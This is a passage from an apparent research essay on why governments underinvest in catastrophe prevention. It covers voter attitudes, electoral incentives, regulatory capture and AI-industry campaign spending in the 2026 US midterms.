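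Cost also had little effect on support. In another experiment, a proposed dam on a river that floods once every ten years would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. Cutting the dam's cost from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from about 6.3 to 6.8 out of 10. *Correcting Myopia* (Weller and Jamieson, 2023) extended this work to public health during the COVID-19 pandemic. In two experiments with more than 3,400 people, information that preparedness works increased support for it, even among those who had thought public health programmes ineffective.

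Disasters may still change what governments do. Experts described the flood danger in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb" months before Katrina, but large-scale action came only after the hurricane, with the 2006 bond. But public attention can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differ, so the figures exaggerate the fall. Healy and Malhotra still conclude that even a disaster like Katrina probably raises interest in preparedness only temporarily.

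### Do voters simply not see prevention?

The surveys and the election results would be consistent if voters wanted prevention but did not notice when politicians provided it. Relief comes after an event that was heavily covered in the news, whereas few people hear about a new drainage channel. Survey respondents were told about the governor's spending, but real voters have to find out for themselves.

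An American programme called Project Impact offers some support for this explanation. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in deciding how to prepare. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra could not rule out that other differences between these communities and the rest of the country explained the gap.

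Their main results also suggest that visibility is only part of the answer. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief that served a whole community, such as clearing debris, even though that work is easy to see. They may not have known that federal money paid for it. But it is at least as likely that people vote for money they receive themselves, in which case publicity alone would not win politicians as many votes for prevention as for relief.

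Healy and Malhotra also found that voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main explanation. Voters did not reward the largest projects either, but even a large project may get little publicity, and the study had no data on news coverage. Researchers could settle the matter by telling randomly chosen voters, before a real election, what their officials had spent on prevention, but none of these studies did so.

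Distrust may also explain why voters don't reward preparation. *When do You Want It?* (Rapeli, Bäck and colleagues, 2021) describes survey experiments in which Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that Americans only slightly preferred quick benefits. They attributed this preference mostly to doubts that politicians would keep long-term promises. When they varied which institution would carry out a policy, people supported long-term policies more if they trusted the institution. If they are right, a government could make prevention more popular by becoming more reliable, as well as by advertising it.

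### What legislators believe

Politicians act on what they believe voters want, whether or not they are right. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that respondents who learned what their state spent wanted it to spend about six times as much on each. Yet legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on the study. Legislators also said they respond less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

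Voters do care about prevention, but politicians who believe otherwise may still be right about how people vote. A legislator who studied Healy and Malhotra's results would reasonably expect relief to win more votes than prevention, whatever people say in surveys. The belief that voters don't care can also be self-fulfilling, because politicians who hold it have little reason to publicize prevention, so voters don't hear about it or reward it. More publicity might break this cycle. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding, and became more willing to support repairs that would require a large tax increase.

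### Dangers that have never occurred

Some of these findings probably carry over to existential risks. If living through a flood does not make people more willing to prepare for one, their lack of experience with engineered pandemics may not make them less willing to prepare for those. People also pay for protection they hope never to use, such as national defence. In a 2006 survey cited by Gilens and colleagues, 78 per cent of Americans called defence very important, and 70 per cent said the same of disaster preparedness. In Gilens and colleagues' own 2023 survey, support for spending on prevention was almost equal among people asked about natural disasters and those asked about public health disasters, which suggests that support extends beyond floods.

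The evidence on cost transfers much less well to AI. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because disasters are common. In 95 per cent of their observations, a county had suffered an event that did at least $50,000 of damage in the three years before an election. Bechtel and Mannino could tell people what preparation might have saved in a hurricane that everyone remembered. Campaigners for AI safety have only forecasts. People can also see a levee keep a town dry during a flood, whereas a government that prevented an AI catastrophe might never be able to show that one had been coming.

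Americans are nonetheless worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent of adults in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. YouGov (2026) found the same view among 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents. But people can think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

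Someone who tells a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. The midterm elections of November 2026 cannot isolate the effect of AI, since the candidates differed on much else. If supporters of both parties want caution, both candidates may promise it, which leaves cautious voters no reason to prefer either on this issue. Voters who want caution also disagree about who should oversee AI, so a candidate who proposes a specific overseer may satisfy only a minority of them. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully, but 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

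## Do elections make politicians neglect the long term?

Even if voters want prevention, the politicians they elect may put off measures that won't show results before the next election or that the next government can cancel. Ogami concludes from the empirical studies that elections can have this effect but often don't, depending on the policy and on how a country shares power.

### Why hidden investments lose

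William Nordhaus gave the classic account of the "political business cycle" in 1975. Before an election, a government stimulates the economy to reduce unemployment. Afterwards, it turns to austerity to control the resulting inflation. The theory seems to assume that voters are fooled every time.

Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, show that politicians may neglect the future even if they fool nobody. In simplified form, their model has two periods with an election between them:

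performance now = leader's ability + effort − investment + luck

performance later = next leader's ability + return on investment + luck

Voters see how well the country is doing now, but not why. A bad year could mean the leader is incompetent, unlucky or investing heavily. Voters re-elect a leader whose results are at least as good as those they would expect from someone of average ability, so a leader can look more able by cutting investment.

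Voters know that leaders underinvest and raise their standard to allow for it, so a leader still wins half the time, as if all leaders had invested properly. Bonfiglioli and Gancia describe the leader as trapped, because one who invested more than voters expected would look less able and would probably lose.

A leader who cared only about the public would invest until the last dollar returned a dollar, after discounting. A leader who also wants to stay in office stops earlier, at the point where

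*βf′*(*i*) = 1 + *βgc*

Here *f′*(*i*) is the return on the last dollar invested, *β* is the discount factor, *c* is the value of holding office, and *g* is the fall in the chance of re-election for each dollar of lost performance. Investing a dollar reduces the politician's expected value from holding office by *βgc*. The table gives an invented example, in which investing *i* million dollars returns 20√*i* million and there is no discounting.

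| Electoral cost per dollar | Investment | Return | Net gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| $0.50 | $44 million | $133 million | $89 million |
| $1.00 | $25 million | $100 million | $75 million |

The model implies that cutting investment helps a leader's chances less when luck matters more, because voters can then infer less about ability from results. Doubling the combined spread of luck and ability halves *g*, which would move a leader from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. In data from 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000, a one-point rise in economic volatility preceded a fall in the budget deficit of about 0.35 per cent of national income. This only weakly supports the model, because governments can also reduce a deficit by cutting investment, as Jacques points out in *Electoral competition and the party politics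 of public investments*.

Elections also have two benefits in this model. Leaders work harder because they want to look able, and voters remove some of the less able ones. A one-term limit would end the neglect of investment but lose both benefits. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find that it might be worthwhile only if the rewards of office are high and long-term policy matters more than effort and selection.

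### What a successor can undo

Suppose a pandemic programme costs $10 billion now and will produce $15 billion in benefits if it runs for twenty years. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a later government will cancel it before it produces any benefit, its expected benefit is $9 billion, which is less than its cost, and a sensible government will not start it. This commitment problem can arise even if voters are patient and know what the government is doing, so publicity won't solve it. Jacques adds that a government may lose office because of the taxes it raised for an investment. Its rivals can then take the benefits without taking the blame for the taxes, or spend the money on something else.

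Companies face the same problem. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that firms invest too little in green technology when they expect governments to reverse their policies. In one study it cites, Lim and Yurukoglu estimated that American electricity utilities would eventually hold 59 per cent more capital if regulators could credibly promise not to reduce the utilities' permitted profits later.

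Governments do sometimes reverse climate policies. Canada repealed the law implementing its commitments under the Kyoto climate treaty in 2012, and Australia repealed its Clean Energy Act in 2014, according to *The political economy of passing climate change legislation* (Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins, 2015). The US Congress repealed many of the Inflation Reduction Act's energy tax provisions in 2025, three years after passing them. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) finds that frequent changes of administration have driven uncertainty about American climate policy to record levels.

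Local politicians in Sweden seem to worry more about their decisions being reversed than about showing results before the next election. For *Do voters' biases impede future-oriented policy-making?*, Cronert and Nyman (2023) surveyed 3,925 councillors and asked those in governing coalitions what mattered in decisions about major investments. The two factors they most often called important were wide support in the council and a low risk that a new government would revoke the decision, ahead of noticeable gains before the next election.

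The prospect of defeat can also encourage investment. A government that expects to lose may build railways or wind farms because its successor will find them hard to undo. This works less well for research budgets and safety inspectorates, which a new government can cut or close within a year.

### Does it matter how near the election is?

If elections make politicians short-sighted, the effect should be strongest just before an election. The studies that Ogami reviews have mixed results on this. Stef and Ashta found that ruling parties in 125 countries produced fewer environmental laws and regulations in the year before a legislative election. Aklin and Urpelainen found that in rich countries, the share of renewable energy grew more slowly in election years. Garmann, however, found no effect of election years on carbon dioxide emissions.

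Ogami also counts Fankhauser and colleagues' work as evidence that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years. They analysed laws in 63 countries from 1990 to 2012. Their estimates imply that democracies passed about 9 per cent fewer laws in election years, while less democratic countries passed about 70 per cent more. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the small drop among democracies is not. The average country passed about one climate law every four years, so a 9 per cent drop would mean about one fewer law every 44 election years.

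American legislators may even become greener as an election approaches. McAlexander and Urpelainen found that members of both parties in the House of Representatives were more likely to support environmental bills before an election. Members with large contributions from the oil and gas industry tended to vote against such bills when an election was distant and they had more freedom to follow their donors, but moved towards the public's position when they had to face voters.

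Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, tested the idea by asking more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians, over three years, to imagine a major bridge in very poor condition. A quick repair would last ten years. A new bridge would last at least sixty, but building it would disrupt traffic for five years, until after the next election. Most chose the new bridge, and those close to an election were no less likely to choose it. Each additional year before the election lowered the probability of choosing it by about one percentage point, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

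Short-term disruption had a larger effect. Support for the new bridge fell by 12 points in the second and third years of the survey, when the question described much worse traffic. However, the new wording also made the quick repair faster and less disruptive, so the traffic may not explain the whole drop. Politicians who thought voters focused on the short term were also 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters looked further ahead, though some may have formed their opinion of voters to fit their own preferences.

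The choice was hypothetical. Canadian local politicians also usually win re-election, so they had less reason than most politicians to fear voters. Sheffer and colleagues also suggest that elections might affect decisions only in the last few weeks or months before the vote. The study is good evidence that politicians don't always become short-sighted near an election, but it can't rule out that they sometimes do.

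Cronert and Nyman looked for a motive that politicians might not admit to. They showed councillors four possible objections to a proposed bike path, such as opposition from motorists. They asked how many would make them less likely to support it, but not which ones. A randomly chosen half saw a fifth item, that construction would not begin until after the next election. This group counted 0.175 more objections on average, which implies that the delay made about 17 per cent of the governing politicians less likely to support the path. The effect was more than three times as large among those who thought their re-election was a toss-up as among those sure of winning.

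Yet Swedish municipalities invest more when elections are closely contested. In earlier work covering 1998 to 2018, Cronert and Nyman used swings in national polls to estimate each local government's chance of staying in power. A drop in that chance from certainty to 50 per cent raised investment by about 0.2 to 0.25 per cent of local economic output.

These results are consistent with each other if politicians' choices depend on whether voters can see the investment. People notice a new park or bridge as soon as construction begins, and the work may create local jobs. A politician in a close race therefore has a reason to start such a project before the election, but little reason to approve one that will start afterwards. Work to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as inspecting laboratories or testing AI systems, is usually more like the hidden investment in Bonfiglioli and Gancia's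 model than like a bridge.

Politicians' support also depends on how the government would pay. Cronert and Nyman asked councillors about a cleaner power plant whose benefits would exceed its cost. The average councillor leaned against the plant if the council had to raise taxes or cut existing spending. Support was about half a point higher on a five-point scale if the council only had to postpone tax cuts and new spending.

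### Do safe politicians look further ahead?

Politicians who are likely to win again can lose a few votes without losing the election, and will probably still be in office to protect the policies they start. The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension reform in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, and concluded that electoral safety was one condition for investing in the long term. Jared Finnegan found that high-income democracies with less electoral competition had higher petrol taxes and invested more in climate policy. Jacobs relied on case studies and Finnegan on comparisons between countries, so other national differences may explain part of the pattern.

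The effect seems to depend on the type of investment. Jacques analysed how much space party manifestos in rich countries gave to different policies. Parties with a better chance of entering government gave more space to technology and infrastructure, as the theory predicts. But parties said most about education when the race was closest, and their chances of entering government made no difference to how much they said about the environment. Jacques suggests that education is different because it quickly benefits parents, pupils and teachers, whose votes parties want. Manifestos are promises, however, and parties in close races may promise more than they deliver.

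In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, weakening the link between a leader's performance and re-election increases investment but also reduces the leader's effort. A country would gain little if its leaders were free to prepare for a catastrophe but had no incentive to do the work.

### Sharing power and paying the losers

Power-sharing can make parties less afraid that a later government will reverse their policies, without protecting any one party from defeat. Under proportional representation, parties win seats roughly in line with their votes, and several usually have to govern together. Johannes Lindvall argues that a party can then accept sacrifices now because it will probably have influence under later governments, either as a coalition partner or as an opponent able to block changes. Where institutions placed strong limits on the executive, Jacques found that the closeness of the election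 had no effect on promises to invest.

Some of the best evidence comes from the oil crises of the 1970s, which raised fuel prices everywhere at about the same time and put pressure on all governments to cut fuel taxes. A 2025 study by Finnegan and others, described by Campos and colleagues, found that countries with proportional representation and strong welfare states kept their taxes high, while countries with majoritarian systems, where one party usually governs alone, let them fall by 20 to 40 per cent in real terms over the next decade. But proportional systems kept fuel taxes high only where trade unions supported them or stayed neutral.

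Sharing power also makes it harder to adopt policies. Fankhauser and colleagues estimate that countries passed roughly 70 to 80 per cent more climate laws in years when the governing party had a majority in every chamber of the legislature. Campos and colleagues cite a study of rich countries that found fewer new climate policies where more bodies could block them. Once a policy exists, the same bodies can protect it. When the German government tried to cut payments for renewable electricity in 2012, the upper house blocked the cuts because states with jobs in renewable energy opposed them. Courts can also protect commitments. The Dutch Supreme Court held the government to a 25 per cent cut in emissions by 2020, although the country met the target partly by buying foreign carbon credits.

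Governments can also reduce opposition to a policy by compensating those who would lose from it. Spain's agreement with its coal regions promised support for communities that lost their mines, and the governing party's vote share rose there by 1.8 percentage points compared with similar places. In the United States, Daniel Kono found that legislators from districts with many jobs in carbon-intensive industries were more willing to vote for policies such as carbon taxes when unemployment benefits were generous.

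Negotiating climate policy with the industries it harms can be slow and expensive. Germany's agreement to end coal power allowed it to continue until 2038 and cost €40 billion in compensation. Researchers disagree about whether regular bargaining between governments, employers and unions helps. Finnegan found that it was associated with stronger climate policy, but another comparison of rich countries found lower carbon prices where such bargaining was more established. Bargaining can win opponents' support, but it also gives them a forum in which to resist. Britain closed its coal plants quickly after 2015 partly because the industry had no such forum.

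### Do autocracies do better?

An autocrat who expects to rule for decades has less to fear from a successor, which might make it easier to plan ahead. Campos and colleagues contrast the stop-start climate policies of the United States and Europe with China, which works to five-year plans and is quickly building solar farms and offshore wind. But nobody can vote out an autocrat who ignores a danger, and few institutions can hold one to a promise.

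Fankhauser and colleagues estimate that, outside election years, democracies passed about twice as many climate laws as other countries. When they compared only clear democracies with clear autocracies, the difference was almost sixfold. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with no difference. Because they adjust for each country's lasting characteristics, both also depend largely on countries whose political systems changed, often while much else was changing too.

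A count of laws is also a poor measure of what a government achieves. At the end of 2013, China had five climate laws, the United States had eight and the European Union had 27. One of China's laws was a national five-year plan, which may have had more effect than several narrow laws elsewhere.

More recent research on emissions is inconclusive. Campos and colleagues report a 2025 study in which better governance, such as less corruption and more effective regulation, was associated with 2 to 12 per cent lower emissions in emerging economies but 23 per cent higher emissions in advanced ones. They suspect that these measures capture how well a state can carry out a policy, not which policy it chooses. A capable government can build coal plants as efficiently as wind farms. Another study, of 169 countries between 2000 and 2021, found that creating a climate ministry reduced emissions by about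 a tonne of carbon dioxide per person after five years, but only where the state was already capable. Neither result shows that autocracies plan further ahead than democracies.

### From climate and pensions to existential risk

Most of this evidence comes from climate policy, pensions and public works, and existential risk differs from them in important ways. Many climate laws bring benefits soon, such as cleaner air or secure energy, and governments often pass them for those reasons. Pension reform affects millions of people who know they will grow old. Climate laws also create groups with a strong interest in keeping them. German support for renewable energy created 338,500 jobs, which gave workers and companies good reason to oppose cuts, but few people's jobs will ever depend on AI safety or laboratory inspections.

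Delay may also be more dangerous with transformative technologies than with climate policy. If a government lets its fuel tax fall for ten years, a later one can raise it again, though the extra emissions will do harm. But a government that suspends laboratory safety rules for one term might allow an accident that nobody can reverse. Slow bargaining helped Germany agree to close its coal plants over almost two decades, but it suits AI much less well than technologies that change slowly, since companies may release several new generations of models within one term of office.

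In other ways, existential risk is easier to deal with. A government can improve its detection of new pathogens without closing an industry or raising the price of driving, so there are fewer losers to compensate. If a danger might arrive within a few years, even a politician who thinks only about the next election has some reason to prepare for it.

Elections don't always make politicians neglect the long term. Countries with regular elections responded differently to the same oil shocks, and close races in Sweden led to more public investment. Institutions can make politicians plan further ahead, but those that researchers have studied mostly protected policies with visible results or organised defenders. Policies to prevent existential catastrophe often have neither, so power-sharing and safer seats might help these policies less than they have helped climate policy and pensions.

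## Do industries capture the bodies that regulate them?

Policies to prevent catastrophe can face well-organised opponents and often lack organised defenders. If a government makes AI companies test their models for longer before release, the companies know what the delay will cost them, while most of the people the tests protect will never hear about the tests. Since the 1960s, some economists have argued that industries in this position usually get the regulation they want.

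### Why a few companies can beat millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson explained the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit 340 million Americans by $10 each. The country would gain $3.4 billion at a cost of $1 billion. The rule would be certain to pass without opposition, but a $50 million campaign against it would halve its chances. That campaign would save each company $100 million on average, so any one of the five would gain by paying for it alone.

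A citizen who spent $50 million to restore the rule's chances would get back $5. The public could match the companies if everyone gave 15 cents, but each person does better by keeping the 15 cents and hoping others will pay. Each company is also tempted to let the others pay, but much less so, because it has a large share of the total at stake.

The problem remains even if each citizen has a lot to gain. At the US transportation department's current value of $14.2 million per life, a rule that lowered everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,420 to each American. That is far too little for anyone to fund a national campaign alone. The companies' owners would get the same safety benefit as everyone else but bear nearly all of the cost.

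George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries can supply the votes and money politicians need, and that politicians can in return offer subsidies or keep out new competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

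Stigler's conclusion is too strong as a general law. The US Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, although most airlines wanted to keep the rules that protected them from competition. Two years later it deregulated road haulage, against the wishes of the big hauliers and their drivers' union. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that the public can win when a politician or campaigner takes up its cause, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Olson's logic is a good reason to expect pressure on regulators, but it isn't enough to predict whether they will give way.

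### Weak rules and rules that keep out rivals

A company that captures its regulator may want weak rules, or strict ones that its rivals can't afford. Suppose a government requires safety tests that cost $20 million. A company with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the tests, while a company with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. The large company might support the requirement for that reason alone.

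Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies, because those companies have the most to gain from shaping them. He would rely instead on general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence. But a rule that burdens small companies more than large ones may still be worth having, and its effect on competition doesn't prove that anyone wrote it to reduce competition.

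For existential risk, weak rules are the more obvious danger, because they leave the hazard in place. Rules that keep out rivals raise prices and give a few companies more power, but they might not make an accident more likely. They could even make one less likely, because inspectors would have fewer companies to watch.

### What someone has to show

People often call a policy captured when they merely dislike it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as an industry's repeated redirection of regulation, by its own intent and action, away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show that:

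- the public interest called for a different policy, on an account that critics can challenge;
- policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted;
- the industry tried to bring about the change, and its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

Suppose a regulator stops requiring outside tests of AI models after companies complain about the tests. The companies' pressure may have worked, the regulator may have found that the tests missed most dangers, or a new president may have ordered every agency to cut its rules. The complaint and the decision are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

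The public interest is especially hard to establish for existential risk, because the right amount of prevention depends on how large the risk is. People who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about whether a lenient rule goes against the public interest.

Because the standard of proof is demanding, some real capture will go unproved, especially when companies make their case in private. A lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that a regulator is independent.

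Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has made the regulation worse, but it still does some good. An AI regulator that carried out lenient inspections might be weakly captured and still worth keeping.

### Channels of influence in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about how the industry might capture regulation in the United States. The table shows the channels the experts mentioned most often.

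| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: gaining officials' deference through prestige | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing news coverage | 7 |

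The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave some goals too much weight. Their answers help identify which channels to investigate, but they don't measure how much any channel changes policy. Experts might often mention a channel that has little effect and rarely mention one that works in secret.

Officials who hope to work for an industry have a reason to please it. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the companies that later hired them. But future employers may also value toughness. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Its results mostly fit the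 idea that lawyers pursue cases aggressively to show their skill, although it found some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

Former officials can also sell their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator.

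An AI regulator would find it hard to avoid capture. Many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, and those companies can pay far more than a government. A long ban on regulators taking industry jobs after they leave would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make it harder to recruit people who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

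**Dependence on industry information.** Regulators may have to rely on companies for facts about their products. Companies can also submit more technical material than officials and public-interest groups can keep up with, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 substantial comments that people and organisations sent to American agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

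In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture, in which businesses flood agencies with research.

Regulators need more than citations, however. A university can cite published papers, but only the company developing an unreleased model may know how it behaved in internal tests. Companies can also share such results in meetings instead of public comments. The study measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it, and earlier research on how agencies use comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues report that some studies find businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But in a study of 854 federal rules,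 about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

Officials may come to see a problem as the industry does without expecting anything in return, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, admire or know socially. A parliamentary inquiry found that Japan's nuclear regulator had grown too close to the power companies before the Fukushima accident of 2011. Cultural capture is the hardest kind of capture to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because an official who agrees with a company may have been persuaded by good arguments.

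### Two AI networks in the 2026 midterms

Campaign money is easier to observe than private meetings or friendships. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, AI companies and their investors used super PACs on a large scale for the first time, and much of their campaign money went through these groups. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

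The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to the campaign finance data in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

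A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) says the terms of both donations forbid using the money to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several employees gave separately to the network's super PACs. Public First Action has also passed money to those super PACs without naming its other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this practice.

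Two parts of one industry were therefore spending against each other, which Olson's simple model doesn't allow for. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the technology writer Molly White says the conflict mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of favouring rules that would benefit its business. That would be the kind of capture that keeps out rivals, but donations can't show whether the critics are right. To find out, someone would have to compare the rules Anthropic supports with those the public needs.

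### How much did they spend?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other published totals range from $29 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different groups or stop at different dates.

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the highest figure, which includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives the lowest, which leaves out the groups that want stricter regulation and predates the final days of the campaign. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) gives $55.5 million, but only up to mid-August. Leading the Future's $37.6 million and the $23.3 million that Public First had spent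 by 22 October make up about $61 million of the $79 million. Other groups and late spending would account for the rest.

Totals for money raised are higher still. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The filings of its super PACs show $80.8 million. The affiliates include a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, counted $237 million raised by 17 groups by June but only $54 million spent. Meta also put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

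Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts all spending by outside groups on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, so the AI super PACs' $79 million was about 2 per cent of the total.

### What happened in the races

The table shows some of the races in which AI groups spent heavily or took clear sides.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
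| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques won the nomination but lost the seat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout won the nomination but lost the seat |
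| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than a fifth of its campaign money against Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. The sums in the table add up to $21.4 million, close to the $21.3 million reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, and Fortune (2026) reports $27 million for both sides combined.

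Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it is hard to attribute that to its money, since Public First spent more and lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he told both companies that he would not take his cues from either. The spending may have kept a prominent advocate of regulation out of Congress, but it did not elect an opponent of regulation.

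In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina, where Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Estimates of what AI groups spent on Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because trackers updated their figures at different times and counted different groups.

On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These results are the clearest sign that the industry can lose when people vote directly on what it wants. But people can oppose a data centre because it is large and may raise local electricity bills, without fearing extinction. Activists may also have sought votes mainly where they expected to win. The measures show that many voters will resist the industry over a visible local cost, but not that they would defend a technical safety rule.

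### Can AI companies buy elections?

These results are good evidence that tens of millions of dollars can't guarantee victory for an industry's candidates, but the money may still have affected the results. Campaign groups often spend most where their candidate is in trouble, so a candidate who receives a lot of money and loses might have lost by more without it.

The national swing to the Democrats also explains some of the losses. Democrats won control of Congress, and half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans. In Kansas, where White counts just $81,000 of AI money, the Republican candidate for the Senate lost too. Other rich donors did as badly. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost his own race. So Graham's defeat doesn't by itself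 show that voters punished her for the AI industry's support.

Win rates can overstate a group's power over elections. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. By late October, contested general election races had received only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending, according to Sledge, so the election tested their power over close races less than the totals suggest.

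Accepting AI money may even have become a political liability. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight wants candidates to use this message, and the advertisements alone don't show that it won votes. But the campaigns thought it was worth paying for, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

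Voters often could not tell that AI was at issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI-linked super PACs in Texas used generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, and ran advertisements that did not mention AI. Candidates who won with the PACs' help had no mandate from voters on AI policy, but they would know who had paid for the advertisements.

### Influence after the election

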